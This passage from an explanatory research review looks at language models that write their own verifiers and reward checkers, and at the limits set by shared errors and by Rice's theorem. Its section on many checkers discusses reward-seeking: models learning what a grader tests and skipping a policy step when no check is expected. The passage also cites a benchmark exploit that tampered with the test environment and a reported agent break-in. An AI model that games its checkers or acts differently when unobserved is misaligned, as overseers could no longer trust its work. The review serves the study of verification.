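The Qwen team concludes from these results that no fixed reward function can remain effective as models become more capable, so verifiers must develop along with them. Training without the monitor supports part of this claim. The fixed reward stopped measuring the intended work, since the share of runs that passed the tests could stay high while the share of clean passes fell sharply late in training.

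The experiment compares a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all, so it does not show that the monitor had to keep changing. A good monitor fixed at the start might have done nearly as well. Chuyifei Zhang found that wrong rewards did not increase even when training continued for twice as long, though the models were much smaller than those companies use.

The claim is also too broad for tasks with a complete specification. Lean's kernel can stay the same while a model learns to prove harder theorems, and a sudoku checker does not become less accurate when the solver improves. A model that solves every problem in the training set stops learning from the reward, but new problems can fix that without a new checker. *The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. That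 rules out a universal checker for software, but a fixed checker can still be sound for particular tasks.

The claim is more convincing when the checker measures only part of what someone wants. If a shop's checker omits the confirmation rule, a more capable agent may find more ways to earn the reward without following the policy. The shop would then have to add the missing rule, which changes both the specification and the checker.

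### Agents that write their own tasks and checkers

A model that writes checkers could also use them to train itself. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Yifei Zhou, Sergey Levine and colleagues (2025) had one model play two roles:

1. As the challenger, the model explores a set of tools and writes a task. It also writes a checking function, an example solution and several examples of failure.
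2. A program runs the function on the examples. It keeps the task only if the solution passes and the failures do not.
3. As the executor, the model attempts the remaining tasks, and the function's verdict becomes the reward in reinforcement learning.

Training on these tasks more than doubled the success of Llama-3.1-8B on two benchmarks for agents that use tools, one of them τ-bench.

Testing each checker on an example solution removes any checker that rejects everything, the most common serious defect in VerifierBench. The model can also choose tasks whose results it knows how to check, which it could not do if a user set the task. But the same model writes both the solution and the checking function, so they may share a mistake. If the challenger writes a refund task without a confirmation rule, its example solution can omit the confirmation and still pass.

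### Changing the verifier while the agent works

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, change a verifier over time without training any model. Their method, UCoE, also changes the harness, which in the main experiments means a limited memory of useful procedures. It works as follows:

1. A model writes several candidate verifiers. Each is a program that combines scores for separate criteria, and a language model supplies scores that require judgment.
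2. The system tests them on pairs of responses. One response in each pair has a deliberate defect, such as a missing requirement, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material.
3. The chosen verifier finds one weakness in the agent's draft, and the agent revises the draft once. The user receives the revision only if the verifier scores it higher by a set margin.
4. An accepted revision can add a general procedure to the memory for later tasks.
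5. From time to time, a model writes new verifiers based on the weaknesses it has seen. A new verifier has to do better than the current one on the same kinds of pairs before it can take over.

UCoE chooses the verifier whose worst result is best. For defect type j, let p_j be the share of pairs in which the verifier picks the better response, and let J_j = 2p_j − 1. The selection score is

¼·min_j J_j.

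Suppose one verifier is right on 95%, 90% and 55% of pairs for three types of defect, and another is right on 80%, 78% and 75%. The first has the higher average, but UCoE chooses the second because its lowest J_j is 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the first. A verifier that does very poorly on one type of defect would keep accepting the same kind of bad revision.

Better selection helps only when the draft and revision differ in quality. If a share q of draft-revision pairs contains one adequate and one inadequate response, raising the verifier's J on those pairs by d raises the share of adequate responses by q·d/2. If q is 0.2 and d is 0.3, the improvement is 3 percentage points.

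On six open-ended benchmarks, evaluators preferred UCoE's responses to the same model's ordinary responses 59.0% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 57.2% with a 27-billion-parameter model. On three benchmarks with checkable results, the average score rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. Most of the gain came from revising the current response. Choosing and changing the verifier contributed less, as did the memory.

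UCoE's verifiers change, but the kinds of pairs used to test them stay the same. Some of these pairs come from comparing the agent's responses with a larger model's, so the standard is partly external. The system can get better at detecting the defects these pairs cover without revealing that they leave out an important one.

### How far a model's own labels go

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studied a stricter case, in which the model received only a set of problems and had to produce every answer, criticism and training label itself. The model judged answers directly and did not write checkers.

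The main tests were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knights". The only consistent solution is that A is a knight and B is a knave. Puzzles with more people are harder.

The model judged each of its answers several times. The system labeled an answer right or wrong only if a large enough share of the judgments agreed, and it discarded the other answers. DPO then made the answers labeled right more probable relative to those labeled wrong. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model revise rejected answers, repeating the process, and moving from easy puzzles to hard ones. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B.

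| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own labels, one round | 40.7% |
| Own labels, with feedback and revision | 42.2% |
| Own labels, repeated rounds | 44.1% |
| Own labels, easy puzzles before hard ones | 44.8% |
| Correct labels, one round | 46.6% |
| Correct labels, best result | 53.3% |

The model's own labels produced at most 62% of the improvement possible with correct labels, and they helped less on hard puzzles. On puzzles with six to eight people, three rounds with the model's own labels raised accuracy from 10.3% to about 20%. One round with its own labels followed by one with correct labels raised it to 30.2%.

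The result depended on model size. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, probably because its judgments were too poor. With feedback and revision, the 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8%, nearly the 53.6% it achieved with correct labels. On more varied reasoning problems, self-labeling improved results only modestly and sometimes made them worse. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training can bring out abilities a model already has but does not reliably teach it to solve much harder problems.

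These puzzles would suit a self-written checker because their rules are complete and a short program can test whether each knight's statement is true and each knave's is false. A model that wrote this program correctly would have nearly perfect labels without an answer key. The experiment therefore measures the limits of a model's judgment but does not show how much of the gap a self-written checker could close.

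*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Xinyu Zhang, 2026) suggests that help from a hand-written checker can matter. Zhang trained a small Qwen model on its own GSM8K solutions for five rounds, starting from an accuracy of 80.5%. Accuracy fell to 73.2% when training used randomly chosen solutions, rose to 85.1% when it used solutions that agreed with the model's most common answer, and rose to 85.8% when it used the answer key to choose solutions.

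Checking the reasoning in each solution, as well as comparing its answer with the key, raised the final accuracy to 91.0%. A program recalculated the arithmetic, looked for values that changed without explanation, and applied simple rules, such as that a count cannot be negative. These checks rejected about a third of the solutions with right answers. Some of the rejected solutions may have been sound, because the program tracked quantities by matching their names. Training still benefited, perhaps because the model produced enough good solutions that losing a few did not matter.

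### Many checkers and reward-seeking

Training on thousands of generated checkers could make it less worthwhile for a model to learn the weaknesses of any one of them, but it could also encourage more general strategies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

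Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A reward seeker reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly, but a model can reward hack without such reasoning. A model may do both or only one. For example, a reward seeker may solve a programming task honestly because it expects a grader to notice cheating.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 rounds. A habit that helps in only one environment has about 1,000 rounds to develop if there are ten environments, but only about ten rounds if there are 1,000. A model that works out what each grader rewards can benefit in all 10,000 rounds in both cases. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

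Generated checkers would provide that variety, since each has its own requirements and mistakes. A model trained on them might learn to predict what the current task's checker tests. For the refund, it would request confirmation if it expected the checker to test for that, and might skip it otherwise. Better checkers would improve its behavior during training but would not necessarily make it follow the policy when it expected no check. If one model wrote all the checkers, they might also miss the same mistakes, and the solver could learn to exploit those gaps on many tasks.

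It is unclear how strong this tendency is. Meinke considers reward-seeking common in current models and cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an action that training had presumably never rewarded directly. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce earlier evidence from Apollo Research and OpenAI that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, but did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after that training. Researchers could test generated checkers in a similar way, by training copies of one model on few or many of them and then giving each copy tasks it believes nobody will check.

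## Whether a self-built checker can supply its own standard

A self-built checker can run exactly as coded and still apply the wrong standard. Researchers disagree about whether a model can find the right standard by itself or needs someone else to supply it.

### A guarantee or better odds

Kambhampati holds that when a system revises its own answers, any guarantee about the final one has to come from a sound verifier outside the model. Self-critique is usually defended on the grounds that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Kambhampati replies that this is true of algorithms that really solve a problem, but that language models only retrieve plausible text, whether they are writing a plan or critiquing one. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which proposed LLM-Modulo, adds that there is no reason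 to expect relevant criticism from a model unless it was trained on corrections as well as correct data.

Newer models have weakened this part of the case. In the 2024 paper, none of six models solved more than 4.3% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. The forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* treated such failures as some of the strongest evidence against general reasoning in language models. Its author changed position after Kambhampati's own group found that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better, even with the names disguised. DeepSeek has also trained a judge to find faults in proofs, which is similar to the training on corrections that earlier models lacked. But the demand for a guarantee applies to stronger models too, because a judge that is right 99% of the time still can't guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

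Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues nearly the opposite in the essay *Self Verification, The Key to AI*. Sutton's "verification principle" is that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Otherwise, a person has to notice and correct each mistake. For example, a robot that learned what a chair is from people's labels needs people to correct it, but it could discover some of its mistakes itself if it could try sitting on things.

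A commenter on the forum post compares scaffolding, the software people build around a model, to the Egyptian army's preparation for the 1973 war. The commenter writes that the army fought above its usual level by scripting and rehearsing its movements, until it reached the end of the script. Scaffolding for one task has the same limit, because each new task needs more of it. The commenter concludes that much of valuable intelligence is the ability to build the scaffolding oneself. Johnson and colleagues' proposals for teaching metacognition have a similar aim. Another commenter objects that some tools, such as a text editor, are useful for a very wide range of tasks. Lean and Z3 are similarly general, but someone still has to state what they should check.

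There is also a practical argument for self-built checkers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a task without a verifier can't be used for self-improvement until someone writes one, and that expert review is too slow for the number of tasks people bring to agents.

Kambhampati wants verification to guarantee that every accepted answer satisfies the specification, which requires a sound verifier. The other side only wants accepted answers to be right more often than unchecked ones, and any verifier that accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones achieves that. Kambhampati notes that nobody can write a sound verifier for tasks like improving an essay, which makes it easy to mistake a model for a competent critic. But insisting on soundness would leave such tasks with no automatic check.

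The positions are closer on checkers that models write as code. A Python interpreter runs the check, so the verdict doesn't depend on the model's judgment at that point, but the standard written into the code still does. Kambhampati and colleagues also want models to help draft domain descriptions, if people correct the drafts before a solver relies on them. The positions still differ on whether anyone besides the model has to approve the standard.

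### Requirements missing from the task

Suppose two shops give an agent the same instruction, "refund the customer", and the same order database, but only one shop requires the customer's confirmation. A model given only the instruction and the database can't tell the shops apart, so it has no basis for writing them different checkers. Any checker it writes will be wrong about unconfirmed refunds at one of the shops.

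The model can still make a good guess. If 80% of shops require confirmation, a checker that always tests for it applies the right rule at 80% of shops. More reasoning or a stronger model cannot improve on that without information about the particular shop. Missing information is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a self-built checker can guarantee the right rule, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can improve the odds of applying it.

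The task text is rarely the only source, however. The model may be able to find a policy document, search records of earlier refunds or, like Veritas, look up rules in a library. It can also ask the shop whether the customer must confirm first, and a single answer would settle the matter for every later refund.

The model can ask that question only if it suspects that there is a rule. One way to find such gaps is to imagine several plausible policies and look for a run that some would accept and others reject, for example one with an unconfirmed refund. This method can find only rules that the model can imagine, so it would probably miss an unusual one, such as a ban on refunds during stocktaking.

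A model can also invent a requirement, as many of the checkers in VerifierBench did. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing every condition in a checker back to the instruction, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment. This would expose conditions with no basis in the task, but not conditions that the task left out.

A programmer given only the same instruction and database would have the same problem. The argument shows that the checker's author needs information from outside the task text, but not that the author has to be a person.

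### Errors that solver and checker share

A checker can miss a requirement even when the text states it, because the model may misread the text. If the solver and the checker misread a task in the same way, the checker will accept the solver's mistake.

Suppose a solver misreads 10% of tasks and otherwise makes no mistakes. The checker also misreads 10% of tasks, and it accepts an answer exactly when the answer fits the checker's reading. When both misread a task, they misread it in the same way. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

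| Relation between the misreadings | Tasks both misread | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same tasks | 100 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 45 | 845 | 45 | 95% |
| Independent | 10 | 810 | 10 | 99% |

In the top row, the checker accepts every answer, so it adds nothing. Running it again, or adding ten more checkers with the same reading, would still leave 90% of the accepted answers right. When the misreadings are independent, only 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, but the checker also rejects 90 right answers because it misread those tasks.

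If each misreads a share m of tasks and their misreadings have correlation φ, both misread a share m² + φ·m(1 − m). The correlation of 0.39 in the middle row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured how often language models make mistakes on the same questions. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

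For k judges with an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ).

With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the vote was right about 94% of the time.

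All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Agreement was still informative, since the majority label was right on just 63.1% of the pairs on which the judges disagreed.

Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

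Kohli found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on two other sets of sentences and on a test of choosing the better of two responses. All these tasks involve picking from a few labels, so the figure may differ for checkers written as code. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity does not explain the whole effect, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

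Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favors people because their own majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them share isn't counted as a mistake.

When one model writes both the answer and the checker, the two are probably more likely to share a misreading of the task than if different models wrote them. Running code can remove some shared errors, such as arithmetic slips, but the code will still contain any misreading. The model's tests of its checker can contain it too. In VerifierBench, some self-tests used only solutions that the checker's mistaken condition allowed.

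### Who checks the checker

If a checker can be wrong, someone has to check it, and that check can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues audited the official checkers they used in VerifierBench but acknowledge that passing the audit does not prove every label correct. Human-written checkers face the same regress, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer them. In practice, several things can stop the regress or at least make another round of checking less necessary.

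A self-built checker can be tested on answers that are known to be wrong, which are easy to produce even for a new task, for example by leaving the database untouched or deleting part of a file. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers has an 11% chance of rejecting all ten in a random sample of ten, and about a 1% chance of rejecting all twenty in a sample of twenty. These figures apply only if the test answers resemble the mistakes that solvers make. The test also needs at least one correct answer, because a checker that rejects everything would otherwise pass.

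Running a solution in the real environment is another way to stop the regress. A payment either appears in the shop's account or does not, regardless of any model's judgment. But the solver must not be able to tamper with the result. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. The official checkers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted the output. A simulator is a weaker substitute because, as Kambhampati and colleagues note, someone has to write it and can make mistakes too.

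The environment also shows only what happened. The database can show that the money went out, but not whether the shop wanted the customer to agree first. Similarly, the robot that tests chairs by sitting on them needs sitting as its goal.

A second model can help to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. Kohli's results suggest that using a model from a different company is not enough to make them differ. Giving the second model different evidence may do more. For example, it could write its own checker from the shop's policy without seeing the first checker. Any run on which the two checkers disagree would then be worth showing to a person.

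Finally, a person can read a short specification. For the refund, it might be: "Accept a run if the customer agreed to the refund, the full price then went back to the original card, and the agent reported this afterwards." A manager could read this in a few seconds and notice that it doesn't exclude orders more than 30 days old. The shop decides its own refund policy, so the manager's approval has an authority that another model's opinion lacks, although the manager may still forget a rule.

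A person can read the sentence without knowing whether the code implements it. Testing the code against known answers can check this, and in mathematics Lean's kernel can check that a proof establishes exactly the statement a person has read. Either way, the person reads one specification for a whole kind of task instead of inspecting every answer.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers use a result from the theory of computation to argue that reliable verification of AI is impossible. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. *Rice's Theorem*, an introduction to the result, notes that no fully general procedure can therefore tell whether code is free of bugs.

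The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program D could decide whether any given program answers every request correctly.

1. Take a program G that does answer every request correctly, and any other program M.
2. Build a program P that first runs M and, if M stops, behaves like G.
3. If M stops, P answers every request correctly. If M runs forever, P never answers at all.
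4. D's verdict on P would therefore reveal whether M stops.

Alan Turing had shown that no program can determine this for every M, so D cannot exist. A similar construction works for other properties.

Several papers from 2026 apply such results to AI safety. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that nobody can formally certify an AI system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. The question is undecidable by Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation, and NP-hard for simpler neural networks, so no known method solves every case of the latter efficiently. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) makes a similar claim about rules for deciding which AI agents to let through.

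Rice's theorem concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory, so it might not apply to real computers, which are finite. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) addresses the finite case with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no procedure can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. The paper concludes that no verifier of alignment can be infallible, complete and tractable at once.

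These theorems concern procedures that must work in every case. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers want to understand particular programs and have verified an operating system. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but anyone can prove Pythagoras' theorem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees, but it also accepts that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

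Checking one output is usually even easier. A sudoku grid, a travel plan or a refund record is finished and limited in size, so a program can compare it with a list of rules and stop, without predicting what the solver will do on other tasks. Rice's theorem does not apply to such a check.

When the output is a program, a checker can run it on a hundred inputs with a time limit and will always reach a verdict about those inputs. To cover all inputs, the checker can require a proof along with the program, as Lean did for the planning programs that Stein and colleagues studied. Such a checker is sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects correct programs that come without a valid proof. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is sound, complete and certain to finish for every program, but a checker can be useful without being complete.

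A self-built checker is a program too, so no program can decide for every such checker whether it is correct. Someone can still test a particular refund checker or prove that it implements a particular policy. The theorem also assumes that the property to be checked is already given, so it has no bearing on whether the model knew that the shop requires confirmation.
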